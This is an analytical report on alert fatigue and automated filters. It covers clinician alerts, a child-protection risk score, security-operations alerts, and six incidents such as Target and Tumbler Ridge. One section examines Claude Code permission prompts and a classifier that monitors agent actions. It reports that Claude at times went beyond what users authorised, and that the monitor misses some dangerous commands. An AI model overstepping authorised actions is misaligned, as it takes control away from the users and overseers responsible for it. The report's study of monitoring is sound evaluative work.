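Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied records of how 112 doctors and nurse practitioners responded to alerts at clinics in and around New York City from 2010 to mid-2013. The clinics' software issued about 1.3 million reminders, for example to give a vaccine, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

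Clinicians who received more reminders accepted a smaller share of them. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% drop in the acceptance rate. About a quarter of reminders were ones the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Each five-percentage-point increase in the share of these repeats was associated with a further 10% drop.

Both results could reflect fatigue, but a clinician who never tired could produce similar numbers. Suppose she has time to act on only a fixed number of reminders per visit. The median clinician saw 3.2 per visit, so one more reminder would reduce her acceptance rate by 24%, which is within the study's margin of error (18% to 40%). Now suppose she ignores all repeats because she has already dealt with them, but treats new reminders as she always has. Raising the share of repeats from 26% to 31% would then reduce her overall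 acceptance rate by about 7%, also within the margin of error (5% to 14%).

The study also tested whether people accepted alerts less often as the months passed, as they should if they simply get used to them. Six new reminders had enough data to test this, and only one showed an early peak followed by a fall. It was a flu-vaccine reminder for older patients, many of whom had probably had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season. Six reminders are too few to rule out habituation, and Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

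### Telling fatigue from good judgment

Acceptance rates alone can't distinguish fatigue from sensible dismissal. For example, a nurse whose alarms are correct 10% of the time might respond in her first week to 90% of the correct alarms and half of the false ones, or 54% of all alarms. A year later, she might respond to only 27%. If she has learned to recognise false alarms, she could still be responding to 90% of the correct ones but only 20% of the false ones. If she is paying less attention, she could be responding to 60% of the correct alarms and 23% of the false ones. Her overall rate is about 27% in both cases, but she misses four times as many real events in the second.

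To tell these apart, a hospital has to know which alarms were correct and check whether staff respond to fewer of the correct ones as their exposure to alarms grows. The accuracy of the alarms also has to stay constant, because otherwise staff may just be reacting to worse alarms. Ancker and colleagues had more than a million alerts and no practical way to judge each one, so they couldn't say which dismissals were mistakes. They cite a chart review in which experts judged clinicians' dismissals of drug-interaction warnings. The only factor linked to inappropriate dismissals was the number of unimportant alerts that arrived at the same time. This is the right kind of evidence for a harmful effect of too many alerts, although Ancker and colleagues count the review among several small studies.

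Asking staff whether they feel tired of alerts also isn't enough to show whether they miss correct ones. In the interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some hospital staff said they felt less fatigue from poor alerts because they had stopped relying on them.

### Wrong scores at a child-protection hotline

Workers at the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to send for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them software that scored each report from 1 to 20, based on public records about the family. The software labeled the highest-risk reports "mandatory", and workers needed a supervisor's approval to leave them uninvestigated.

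The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the software had calculated some scores as if parts of a family's history didn't exist. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020) recalculated the scores that workers should have seen and compared them with the workers' decisions.

Workers referred 66% of the reports with a mandatory label for investigation, but only 57% of those labeled by mistake. They handled scores that were too low even better. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they referred almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. They referred reports that should have carried the mandatory label at about the same rate however low the displayed score was. That rate should have fallen sharply with the score if the workers had relied on low scores as the students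 in the flight simulator relied on a silent monitor.

Workers had information that didn't depend on the score. They had heard the call, and they could look up the family's records in the county's data system, which still showed the missing history correctly. They had also learned to make these decisions before the software arrived. The software gave a number with no explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues think a list of the inputs might have exposed the fault, but might also have persuaded workers that they needn't check the records themselves. The researchers couldn't test any of these possibilities, and they wondered whether workers hired after the software arrived would do as well.

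The workers could have departed from the score most often when it was wrong without noticing any errors, if they gave a lot of weight to the call and the records and only a little to the score. But they didn't ignore the software. The investigation rate for reports that deserved the mandatory label rose from 58% before the software was introduced to 71% afterwards, partly because workers now needed a supervisor's approval to decline to investigate.

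The evidence that workers resisted scores that were too high is weaker. They were less likely to follow an inflated score only at the top of the scale, and even there they investigated 57% of the wrongly labelled reports, nearly the rate for truly high-risk reports before the software was introduced. The label may therefore still have led to some unnecessary investigations. To measure how many, the researchers would need similar reports from the same period without the label.

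Most of the errors were also small. A "wrong" score here means one that differs from what the working software would have shown. The corrected score is only a prediction, so it can't show which children were in danger. Some evidence suggests that the workers chose well. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. But there is no such outcome to check for families that workers decided not to investigate.

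Bad advice can mislead people even when they have the right information. In the survey by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians had each patient's history, test results and X-ray, but the AI's wrong scores still misled them. The call workers were making real decisions about children, and the faulty scores they saw were mixed in with mostly reasonable ones. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered.

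### Permission prompts from AI agents

Claude Code, made by Anthropic, is a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software for a user. It traditionally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. This prompt works like an alert, and the safeguard fails if the user approves a dangerous command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

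The approval rate alone doesn't show that people are inattentive. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who refused exactly those would approve the other 99.9%. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, so they evidently can object. But a plan contains many choices a user might want to change, whereas a single command is usually a routine step in work the user has already requested.

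The rate also covers only the prompts that people still see. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks turned off. These users may have been tired of prompts, or may have correctly judged most to be pointless. Either way, they would no longer see a prompt before some dangerous commands.

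Planting a dangerous command is a better test because the right answer is then known. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment and replaced the text of one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked it. The blocking rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The drop from 17% to 5% is consistent with fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Testers who click through prompts quickly may reach 50 sooner, so the later group could have contained more careless people. Fatigue during the session also can't explain most of the failures, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early on. They may have brought the habit of approving from their ordinary work, and may also have taken less care because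 the code wasn't theirs and nothing they valued could be damaged.

Anthropic ran the study while preparing to replace most prompts with "auto mode", in which a second AI model blocks actions it classifies as dangerous. That model blocked 89% of the same planted commands. The testers had blocked only six of the 116 it missed, so using both would have raised the total to just 89.6%. The model did somewhat worse on a small set of real cases, missing 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what a user had authorised, according to Anthropic's earlier article. The same article said that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully checked every prompt.

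Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most of Anthropic's subscription plans in August 2026. Users no longer get a prompt for an action that the model wrongly considers safe, so dangerous commands are now missed mainly because of the filter's false negatives rather than users' over-approval. Anthropic compared auto mode with manual approval in real use and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 2.4% of auto mode sessions and 6.3% of manually approved ones. But users had chosen their own mode, and another AI model graded the harm. The comparison also covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged for review, so it can't show how often auto mode lets harm through unnoticed.

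## Surveys, interviews and alert records from security operations centres

A *security operations centre* (SOC) is a team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) reports that a typical SOC has about ten full-time staff and that 79% of SOCs operate around the clock. Much of the evidence on the alerts that SOCs miss comes from surveys and interviews, and companies that sell alert-handling software paid for many of the surveys.

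Sensors on laptops, servers and network links compare activity with *signatures*, patterns that known attacks leave behind. A match produces an alert, usually labelled with a severity from "informational" upwards. Most SOCs collect their alerts and logs in one central system, which combines related alerts using rules that the staff write. A junior analyst then closes each alert as harmless or escalates it to a more senior colleague.

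### What analysts call a false positive

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 SOC staff online and interviewed 21 people from seven SOCs, five of them in the UK. They recruited through senior managers, so the sample wasn't random. Fourteen of the 20 survey respondents agreed that their tools frequently raised false alarms, and two disagreed.

The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate for one SOC. The analyst said, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". Figures from two survey respondents differed widely. One found a real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, and the other found 50 legitimate alerts in every 200.

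Some interviewees distinguished false alarms from *benign triggers*, alerts that correctly match a signature but have a harmless explanation. For example, a signature may detect an outdated version of Java that a company knows about and keeps for a business reason. One company sold a piece of furniture called a "drop table", which is also a command for deleting part of a database, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. The analysts couldn't turn the signature off because they needed it to catch real attacks.

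Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most so-called false positives are benign triggers. This is plausible, but they didn't classify and count any alarms. The clearest support comes from an incident responder, who worked at a different SOC from the analyst who gave the 99% figure.

Wrong matches and benign triggers both waste an analyst's time, but they need different fixes. A better signature can prevent a wrong match, whereas only someone who knows the organisation can recognise a benign trigger. Analysts often lack that knowledge. One team investigated a flood of strange network traffic before learning that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling them. Muting benign triggers is also risky because, according to the incident responder, they can look exactly like malware.

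Analysts who work for an outside company have a further reason to pass on doubtful alerts. Interviewees said that these analysts raised many alarms with customers because they feared looking incompetent or incurring fines if they stayed silent. This leaves customers with more false alarms to check.

The distinction may also help explain why studies disagree about false positives. Alahmadi and colleagues report that the SOC staff interviewed for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) did not consider false positives a significant problem. Staff who count only wrong matches as false positives could truthfully say this while spending most of the day on benign triggers.

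### Severity labels as a second threshold

A sensor's threshold determines whether it generates an alert. If analysts open only alerts labelled medium or higher, the severity label acts as a second threshold that determines whether anyone sees the alert.

Suppose a company suffers 100 attacks. Its sensors produce alerts for 90 of them but label ten of those alerts "low", and the SOC's rules keep low-severity alerts out of the analysts' queue. The vendor can truthfully report a sensitivity of 90%, but analysts have a chance to catch only 80 attacks. An investigator who finds one of the ten unread alerts after a break-in might wrongly think an analyst overlooked it.

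A severity label can be a poor guide to which alerts are worth reading. The rule for setting thresholds depends on how likely an alert is to be real and how much harm a miss would do, and a single word can't convey both. A sensor may also lack the data to tell whether a strange login is on a spare test machine or the payroll server. Schonberg (2026), in *Alert fatigue is costing you*, complains that each security tool assigns severity without evidence from the others. He markets a competing product, but several of Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees also criticised alerts for lacking context. In their survey, 47% of respondents said they processed alerts by severity, and 58% said they used their knowledge of normal network activity.

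A "mitigated" label, which security software applies to threats it has classed as dealt with, can also stop people from looking. The Hacker News reports that the security company Intezer scanned the memory of machines behind 82,000 alerts and found 2,600 active infections, 51% of which the original software had marked as mitigated. About 1.6% of all the scans therefore found an active infection with that label, though the rate among ordinary machines could be much lower if Intezer scanned the more suspicious ones.

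### The report on 25 million alerts

The scans are part of Intezer's *Analysis of over 25M security alerts* (2026), which covers alerts from the company's customers. Intezer sells AI software that investigates every alert, whatever its label. Intezer's Schonberg writes that nearly 1% of confirmed incidents began as low-severity or informational alerts. From this he estimates that a typical organisation with 450,000 alerts a year has about 50 real threats that nobody investigates.

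The Hacker News wrongly calculates 1% of 450,000 alerts as roughly 54, when it is 4,500. The estimate of 54 is correct only if the 1% applies to about 5,400 confirmed incidents a year, or 1.2% of the organisation's alerts. Schonberg's wording indicates that the 1% does refer to confirmed incidents, and Cyber Jack's *Enterprises Are Still Training Themselves to Miss Real Cyberattacks* also describes it as a share of all verified incidents. However, neither Schonberg nor The Hacker News gives the figure of 5,400.

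Schonberg's figures for endpoints (laptops, servers and similar machines) have a related problem. He writes that nearly 2% of confirmed endpoint incidents began as low-severity or informational alerts, but later in the same post he writes that 1.9% of low-severity and informational endpoint alerts were real incidents. If both are right, the same group of incidents makes up about 1.9% of each total, so Intezer's customers had about as many confirmed endpoint incidents as low-severity and informational endpoint alerts. That would be surprising, since SOCs supposedly ignore these alerts because there are so many and they so rarely matter. One of the two statements is probably a misreading of the other.

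The difference affects whether analysts should read these alerts. Suppose 300,000 of the organisation's 450,000 alerts are low-severity and 54 of those are real. At ten minutes an alert, analysts would work for about 930 hours to find each real threat. If 1.9% were real, it would take them about nine hours. Ignoring the alerts could be a sensible use of staff at the first rate but would be hard to defend at the second.

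It is also unclear how many of the 54 low-severity threats were real. Intezer's software made most of the judgments and passed fewer than 2% of alerts to a person. The Hacker News puts the software's accuracy at 98%. If that means 2% of its verdicts were wrong, it would make 9,000 mistakes a year on 450,000 alerts, more than the 5,400 incidents it confirmed. A small share of those mistakes could account for all 54 threats, unless people checked them separately.

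Even if all 54 incidents were real, a SOC that ignored low-severity alerts might still catch some of them, because an attack that begins with a minor alert can trigger a more serious one an hour later. In Canale's simulations, some attacks could still be detected after one alert was closed because another stayed open. The 54 are therefore better read as incidents that began with a low-severity alert than as a count of missed events.

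### The SANS figures

The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, is the usual source for the claim that SOCs never investigate nearly half of their alerts. The figure appears in Fuchs (2026), *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, which SANS published in March. TandemTrace sponsored the paper, which uses the company's AI platform as an illustration.

Fuchs writes in the abstract that, according to the 2025 SANS survey, two-thirds of SOC teams can't keep pace with their alerts. Fuchs also writes, without naming a source, that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated "in many organizations". In the key findings of its summary of the paper, the SANS Institute attributes both figures to the survey and omits "in many organizations". The omission changes the claim, because many organisations could leave nearly half their alerts uninvestigated while the typical one leaves far fewer.

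Neither figure appears in Crowley's report on the 2025 survey. They may come from answers he left out, but a reader of his report can't check what SANS asked or how many people answered. BriefGlance's *AI Overload* still cites the two-thirds figure as support for a separate study by the security company Crogl.

The SANS summary also states that a company with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 analysts to spend ten minutes on each one. The arithmetic is right for eight-hour shifts, but at one minute per alert the company would need about nine, close to the size of Crowley's typical SOC. The number of analysts needed therefore depends almost entirely on how many alerts need a full ten minutes.

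*2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports answers from 444 security staff. Asked to select everything that triggers a response from their SOC, 86% chose endpoint alerts, 78% automated alerts from the central system, 77% reports from users and 63% evidence from their own searches for hidden attackers. These percentages are shares of respondents, not of incidents, but they show that most SOCs have some way to learn about attacks that their sensors missed.

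### Four vendor surveys

Other surveys give a wide range of figures for ignored alerts. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) describes the Crogl study, in which the average organisation had seven staff to handle its alerts. TechIntelPro's *Vectra AI 2026 Report Reveals Persistent Gap* (2026) covers a survey of 1,450 practitioners and managers. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) presents Prophet Security's survey of 250 people, and Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) reports its main result. BridgerWise Research's *AI in the SOC* (2026) presents a TandemTrace-sponsored survey of European practitioners.

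| Company behind the survey | Alerts per day | Result as published |
|---|---|---|
| Crogl | 4,330 on average | 37% investigated |
| Vectra AI | 2,992 on average | 63% unaddressed |
| Prophet Security | About 100 (median), close to 1,000 (mean) | 28% uninvestigated on average |
| TandemTrace | – | 24% ignored or closed without investigation |

All four companies sell AI products to security teams, so they benefit from high figures. The figures may still be accurate, and TandemTrace's 24% is much lower than the "nearly half" in the SANS paper that TandemTrace sponsored the same month.

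Differences in wording probably explain part of the range. An analyst may close an alert after a glance, or a rule may merge it with 50 duplicates, and one respondent could count such alerts as investigated while another counts them as ignored. Network Intelligence's *SOC Alert Triage* describes an older IBM survey that found analysts assess half of the alerts they are supposed to assess in a day. That figure excludes any alerts that analysts are not expected to read.

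The method of averaging can matter even more. Suppose nine SOCs each receive 100 alerts a day and investigate all of them, while a tenth receives 10,000 and investigates 30%. The average SOC leaves 7% of its alerts uninvestigated, but 64% of all the alerts go uninvestigated. The gap between the median and the mean in Prophet Security's survey suggests that alert volumes are this uneven. A percentage is hard to interpret unless the survey's publisher explains which average it used.

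Expert Insights also reports that 60% of Prophet Security's respondents said an alert that nobody investigated had later become a material incident, which included data exposure, disruption and anything that "created business risk". The 60% is a share of respondents, not of alerts. A SOC that receives 100 alerts a day and ignores 28 of them ignores about 10,000 a year, and a respondent could answer yes if just one of those became an incident.

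### What staff can and cannot report

Security staff know roughly how many alerts they open and whether the queue is growing, so their survey answers are reasonable evidence of strain. In a Trend Micro poll of 2,303 security staff and decision-makers, 51% felt that alerts were overwhelming their team (Security Magazine, *70% of SOC teams overwhelmed by threat volume*, 2021).

Staff know much less about attacks that nobody noticed. Alahmadi and colleagues' respondents mostly agreed that their tools raised many false alarms, but they split on whether the tools frequently missed attacks, with five agreeing, six disagreeing and nine neutral. The usual performance measures don't show how many attacks were missed. In the 2026 SANS survey, 70% of respondents reported the number of incidents handled, but Crowley points out that this measures how busy a SOC is, not whether it caught the right threats.

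The answers also depend on who responds. Crowley found that 59% of security executives believed management paid close attention to hiring and keeping SOC staff, compared with 32% of practitioners. In surveys of both managers and analysts, such as Vectra AI's, the results on ignored alerts may therefore depend on the proportion of each.

People's explanations for missed alerts are useful for deciding what to investigate, but they don't establish the cause. TechRadar's *IT teams are being hit with outages due to missing vital alerts* reports a survey by the software company Splunk of general IT teams, not SOCs. In it, 61% of respondents blamed stress and missed alerts on having too many separate tools, 54% on false alerts and 34% on the volume of alerts. An engineer who missed an alert can't easily know whether she would have caught it on a quieter day. Blaming fatigue for a particular breach,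 such as the one at the retailer Target in 2013, requires evidence of who saw the alert and why they didn't act. Tilbury and Flowerday (2024), in *The Rationality of Automation Bias in Security Operation Centers*, argue the opposite concern, that analysts will rely too much on automated aids, but they base this on research on automation in general and don't measure missed attacks.

Testing analysts on alarms with known answers gives more direct evidence. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed 12 SOC employees real alarms from their own SOC and asked whether each indicated a real security problem. The employees were right 83% of the time but could rarely give a correct justification. The 17% they got wrong could include false alarms they judged real as well as attacks they dismissed, so it isn't a miss rate. They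 also knew that researchers were asking about each decision, and probably took more care than they would with the hundredth alert of a shift.

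## Investigations of missed events and mishandled alerts

Investigations can sometimes show why a team missed a particular attack, which surveys can't do. Investigators can find out whether the filter received the relevant data, whether it raised a flag, who saw the flag and what that person did. The six cases in this section come from a hospital, two school districts, a bank, a retailer and an AI company.

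| Case | Was the event in the filter's data? | Did the filter flag it? | Who saw the flag? | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erlanger hospital, 2025 | At least partly | No | Nobody | Colleagues noticed that the thief was impaired |
| Antioch High School, 2025 | Apparently not | No | Nobody | The shooting happened without a warning |
| TD Bank, 2018–2024 | Mostly not | Not where the filter had no data | Nobody | The payments went through |
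| Target, 2013 | Yes | Yes | Security staff | They decided it needed no immediate follow-up |
| Tumbler Ridge, 2025–2026 | Yes | Yes | OpenAI staff | They banned the account but did not tell the police |
| Kenwood High School, 2025 | There was no gun | Yes, wrongly | 15 people | Three officials cancelled the alert, but the principal reported it |

The better-supported causes in these six cases are gaps in coverage, a high bar for calling the police and a cancellation message that one person says she didn't see. The records give little support to the explanation that people trusted software too much, and there is no good evidence in any of the cases that a reviewer stopped looking because the software raised no alert.

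### Stolen fentanyl at Erlanger

Around June 30, 2025, staff at Erlanger Baroness hospital in Chattanooga, Tennessee, reported that a nurse anaesthetist was slurring his words and swaying with his eyes closed while on duty. He failed a drug test and lost his job. He later admitted that since March he had been taking fentanyl left over from operations.

The hospital used Sentri7, AI software that looks for signs of drug theft in medication records. Such programs compare data from electronic medicine cabinets with patients' health records. CBS News' *At a Tennessee hospital, a nurse stole fentanyl and AI missed it* reports that the hospital audited the nurse's records and found about five instances of missing drugs that Sentri7 had not flagged. According to a Tennessee Board of Nursing disciplinary order, the audit also found that the drugs he took out did not match the leftovers recorded as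 discarded, and the software should have flagged these mismatches too.

The data therefore showed at least part of the theft, but perhaps not most of it. The nurse told investigators that he used the leftover fentanyl once or twice a week at first and daily by June. Even once a week would come to about 17 occasions over the four months, compared with the five instances. The other mismatches may account for the rest, or some thefts may have left no mismatch, because the amounts still match if someone records leftover fentanyl as discarded and then keeps it.

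People who know the software disagree about why it failed. The board wrote that Sentri7 was in its "initial learning phase" at the hospital. An executive at Wolters Kluwer, which sells the software, did not discuss Erlanger but said that there is no such phase, because the company trains the software on nine to 12 months of past data when a new hospital installs it. Terri Vidals, a consultant on drug theft, questioned whether the cause was user error, since catching this kind of theft is one of the software's most basic functions. Jacob Smith, a pharmacist in charge of drug security at Johns Hopkins Medicine, has found such software less effective in operating rooms, where staff dispense and record drugs differently.

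"User error" could mean, for example, that the hospital failed to connect the surgery centre's records properly, which would be a gap in coverage. It could also mean that Sentri7 raised a flag that nobody opened, in which case the board's order is wrong. A log of Sentri7's alerts between March and June would largely settle the question, but the hospital and the company declined to discuss the case, and two state agencies said they had no other documents about it.

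The order is also a weak source on the software. The board wrote it to settle a case against a nurse's licence, and settling it didn't require anyone to test Sentri7. The finding about the missed discrepancies came from the hospital's own audit, and the hospital would look better if the software were at fault.

Over-reliance is possible here, but only by the hospital, not by an individual reviewer. Hospital staff used to compare these records by hand, but software has largely taken over the job in the past decade. Erlanger would have over-relied on Sentri7 if it had cut back its own checks because it expected the software to find thefts. The order, as CBS News describes it, does not cover what checks the hospital did before or after it installed the software.

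Hospitals had some reason to trust the product. In a 2022 study, researchers ran an earlier version on two years of records from ten hospitals to look for 22 nurses known to have stolen drugs. It found all 22, between a week and a year and a half sooner than people had. The study's main author worked for the company that then owned the software. Even at face value, finding 22 out of 22 is compatible with a true sensitivity of about 87%. Because hospitals had already caught all of these nurses, the study can't show how well the software finds thieves nobody else would catch.

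### No alert at Antioch High School

On January 22, 2025, a 17-year-old student shot and killed another student in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, wounded others and then killed himself. The school district had a two-year, $1 million contract with Omnilert, whose software searches security-camera images for guns. The software raised no alert before or during the shooting.

The district and Omnilert explain the missed gun slightly differently. Musa, in *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*, reports the district's view that the shooter was too far from the cameras. Omnilert's chief executive told Gizmodo that the weapon was not visible from where the cameras were. In a later statement to WPLN News, the company added that the district had put the software on only about a quarter of the school's cameras. One of these was in the cafeteria, but it pointed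 at a different part of the room.

If a monitored camera recorded the gun from too far away for the software to recognise it, the miss was a false negative, and a better model could help. If no monitored camera recorded the gun, the failure was in coverage, and a better model would be useless. The footage could show which account is right, but the accounts come from the buyer and the seller, who both have an interest in how the blame is divided.

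Omnilert points out that the same cafeteria camera later alerted on police officers who had drawn their guns. This is good evidence that the camera was working and connected, but it doesn't show that the software would have recognised a student's handgun at the distance in question.

A district spokesperson had said that Omnilert was in use at all its schools. That can be true even if three-quarters of the cameras in one school had no software, but a parent who heard it could easily have imagined more protection than there was. Landymore reports in *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble* that a student who survived the shooting is suing Omnilert and the company that installed the system. One claim, described in SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief*, is that Omnilert failed to warn schools about known limits on camera placement, lighting and distance. If the district bought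 the system without understanding those limits, it relied on the software too much when it decided where to install it. The failure-to-warn claim remains an allegation, and Omnilert responds that the district chose the cameras.

Better coverage might not have changed the outcome. Omnilert believes the student kept the gun hidden until he started shooting. Its chief executive says the software detects a visible gun in under a second and that an emergency response usually begins within 20 seconds. But Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union told CNN that a shooter usually takes the weapon out just before using it. In that case, the system could have brought help sooner but could hardly have prevented the first shots.

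The district has since added the software to more cameras and installed weapon scanners from another company, Evolv. These changes fit the coverage explanation, though a district under public pressure would probably have bought more equipment whatever the cause.

### Payments that TD Bank chose not to monitor

TD Bank had a larger gap in coverage, and its analysts received no alerts on the payments it left unmonitored. The bank admitted to the gap when it pleaded guilty in October 2024, so this cause is the best established of the six.

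According to the Justice Department, the bank made no substantial change to its monitoring rules from 2014 to 2022, although its regulators and auditors had raised concerns. Executives held compliance spending down under what they called a "flat cost paradigm". The managers responsible knew the monitoring had serious weaknesses, so the absence of alerts can't have reassured them much, and automation bias is a poor description of their failure. They accepted risk to save money, as U.S. Bank had when it capped its alerts.

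Missing coverage doesn't explain all of the bank's failures. Some employees noticed a crime and let it continue, and connecting more payments to the filter would have done little about that. Prosecutors described three networks that moved more than $670 million through the bank's accounts between 2019 and 2023. The largest moved about $470 million. Its members deposited much of that as cash at branches, where staff could see it whether or not any software scored it, and gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000. One employee asked how a customer's activity could not be money laundering, and a colleague answered that it certainly was.

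### The Target alerts

In late 2013 attackers stole about 40 million payment card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million customers from the American retailer Target. Staff of the US Senate's commerce committee analysed the theft in *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). A *kill chain* is the series of steps an attacker must complete, from first research to carrying off the data, so a defender can stop the attack by blocking any one of them.

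The attackers entered the network with credentials stolen from a heating and refrigeration contractor. They reached the checkout terminals and installed software that copied card numbers. On November 30 they installed more software to send the numbers out of the network, and Target's detection system, made by FireEye, raised alerts. It raised more alerts on December 2, the day the attackers began sending the data out. Target removed most of the malicious software on December 15, three days after the Justice Department contacted it about the theft.

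The filter therefore worked early enough to matter. According to press reports used by the committee staff, a monitoring team in Bangalore passed the alerts to Target's security team in Minneapolis, which took no effective action. The staff relied largely on such reports and on testimony, and did no forensic work of their own. They wrote that Target "appears" to have failed to respond.

In March 2014, a Target spokeswoman gave a different account, saying that the team had evaluated the activity and decided that it did not warrant immediate follow-up. If so, the analysts read the alerts but misjudged them, and it is unclear whether a shorter queue would have prevented the mistake.

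Many people cite the breach as an example of alert fatigue, and it may be one. A correct alert got no response, but the reason is not clear from the published accounts. To find out, investigators would need to know how the team had been handling similar alerts that autumn and what else it was working on that Thanksgiving weekend.

The Target case is a poor example of over-reliance. Target had reportedly switched off a FireEye feature that could delete malicious software automatically. Companies often do this because a mistaken deletion can break a program that the business needs. Target therefore left the decision to people, who gave a correct alert too little weight.

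The missed alerts were only one of several failures that allowed the theft, though probably the most memorable one. By the committee staff's method, Target could also have stopped the attack by restricting the contractor's access or by separating its sensitive systems from the rest of the network.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

OpenAI's filter also worked in the case of the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The company has said it identified the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, through automated tools and human investigation, and banned it for misuse connected with violence. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026), OpenAI said it had considered alerting the police but did not. The Wall Street Journal had reported in February that about a dozen employees discussed the account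 and some wanted to contact the Canadian authorities.

After the flag, OpenAI made two decisions with different thresholds. It banned accounts that broke its rules on violence, but told the police only if it saw a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. It judged that this account did not meet the threshold for telling the police.

It can be reasonable to set these thresholds far apart. A mistaken ban deprives a user of an account, whereas a mistaken referral can bring armed officers to the home of someone who was writing a crime story. Suppose a company bans 1,000 accounts for violent content and one of the owners later commits an attack. Referring all 1,000 would be right only if failing to refer the attacker is at least 999 times as bad as a needless referral. That test seems easy to pass for a mass shooting if a referral would always prevent it, but the police may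 not be able to prevent the attack even with a warning. If they could do so one time in ten, the attack would have to be about 10,000 times as bad as a needless referral. Judging OpenAI's threshold would require real values for these numbers, and the public accounts of the case don't include them.

A ban without a referral also closes the account the company was watching, and the person can open another, a drawback the calculation leaves out. After the attack, OpenAI said that the shooter had opened a second account and that it found this account only after the police released the shooter's name.

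OpenAI changed its policy within weeks. In a letter to the Canadian government in late February 2026, it said that its referral criteria were now more flexible and no longer required a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. It also promised a direct point of contact for the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. It said that the new rules would have led it to refer the account it banned in June 2025.

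The company has therefore conceded that the decision depended on where it set its threshold. A referral might not have prevented the shooting. Canadian police already knew of the shooter because they had visited the shooter's home over mental health concerns. An investigation would have to establish what police could lawfully have done with the chat records in June 2025, eight months before the attack.

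The people suing OpenAI make stronger claims. The parents of a girl who was critically wounded allege that the company knew the shooter was planning a mass attack. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports that people who were at the scene filed 30 further complaints in a San Francisco federal court in September, accusing the company's executives of putting its public image ahead of public safety. If the company's internal messages become evidence in court, they could show whether staff applied the threshold honestly or whether someone overruled them for other reasons. Based on what is public now, the problem was the threshold for referral rather than the software's sensitivity or blind trust in it, since people looked at the flag and debated it.

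### A cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

A needless police response caused harm in Baltimore County, Maryland, whose schools use the same gun-detection product as Nashville's. On the evening of October 20, 2025, a 16-year-old student was sitting outside Kenwood High School with friends after football practice. He had been eating a bag of Doritos, and Omnilert's software flagged something in his hand as a possible gun.

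Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a police department representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
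| 7:23 p.m. | The first police officer arrives |

The officers pointed guns at the students, handcuffed them and found no weapon.

People who saw the same image disagreed about what it showed. The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips* reports that Omnilert's monitoring team looked at it first and passed it on as a likely gun. A company spokesman said that it still looked like a gun to most people, even when they knew it wasn't one. The student, who saw the picture when the police showed it to him, said that it looked like a bag of chips. The three officials judged the image correctly and quickly. Only they were responsible for validating or cancelling the alert, and the other school staff on the list received it for information.

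According to The Baltimore Banner, the principal told investigators from Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education that she noticed the cancellation only after she had watched the video, tried to reach the safety staff and spoken with the police, who by then had cleared the school grounds. The alert and the cancellation arrived as text messages. She had followed a link in the alert and was enlarging the picture on her phone, and the investigators thought someone doing this could easily miss the second message.

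Fifteen people received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The district said it had trained principals before it switched the system on, but it gave the investigators no attendance records. The investigators found that nobody had received individual training. A district spokeswoman was also unsure of the rules. She first said the principal had followed protocol, then clarified that administrators are supposed to contact the central safety office.

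The students sued in November 2026, alleging that the principal overrode the cancellation, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. It was a commission error if she read the cancellation and called the police anyway, but a communication failure if she hadn't seen it. The inspector general's account supports the second explanation, although it relies partly on the principal's own statements. Her phone's records might show when she opened the message.

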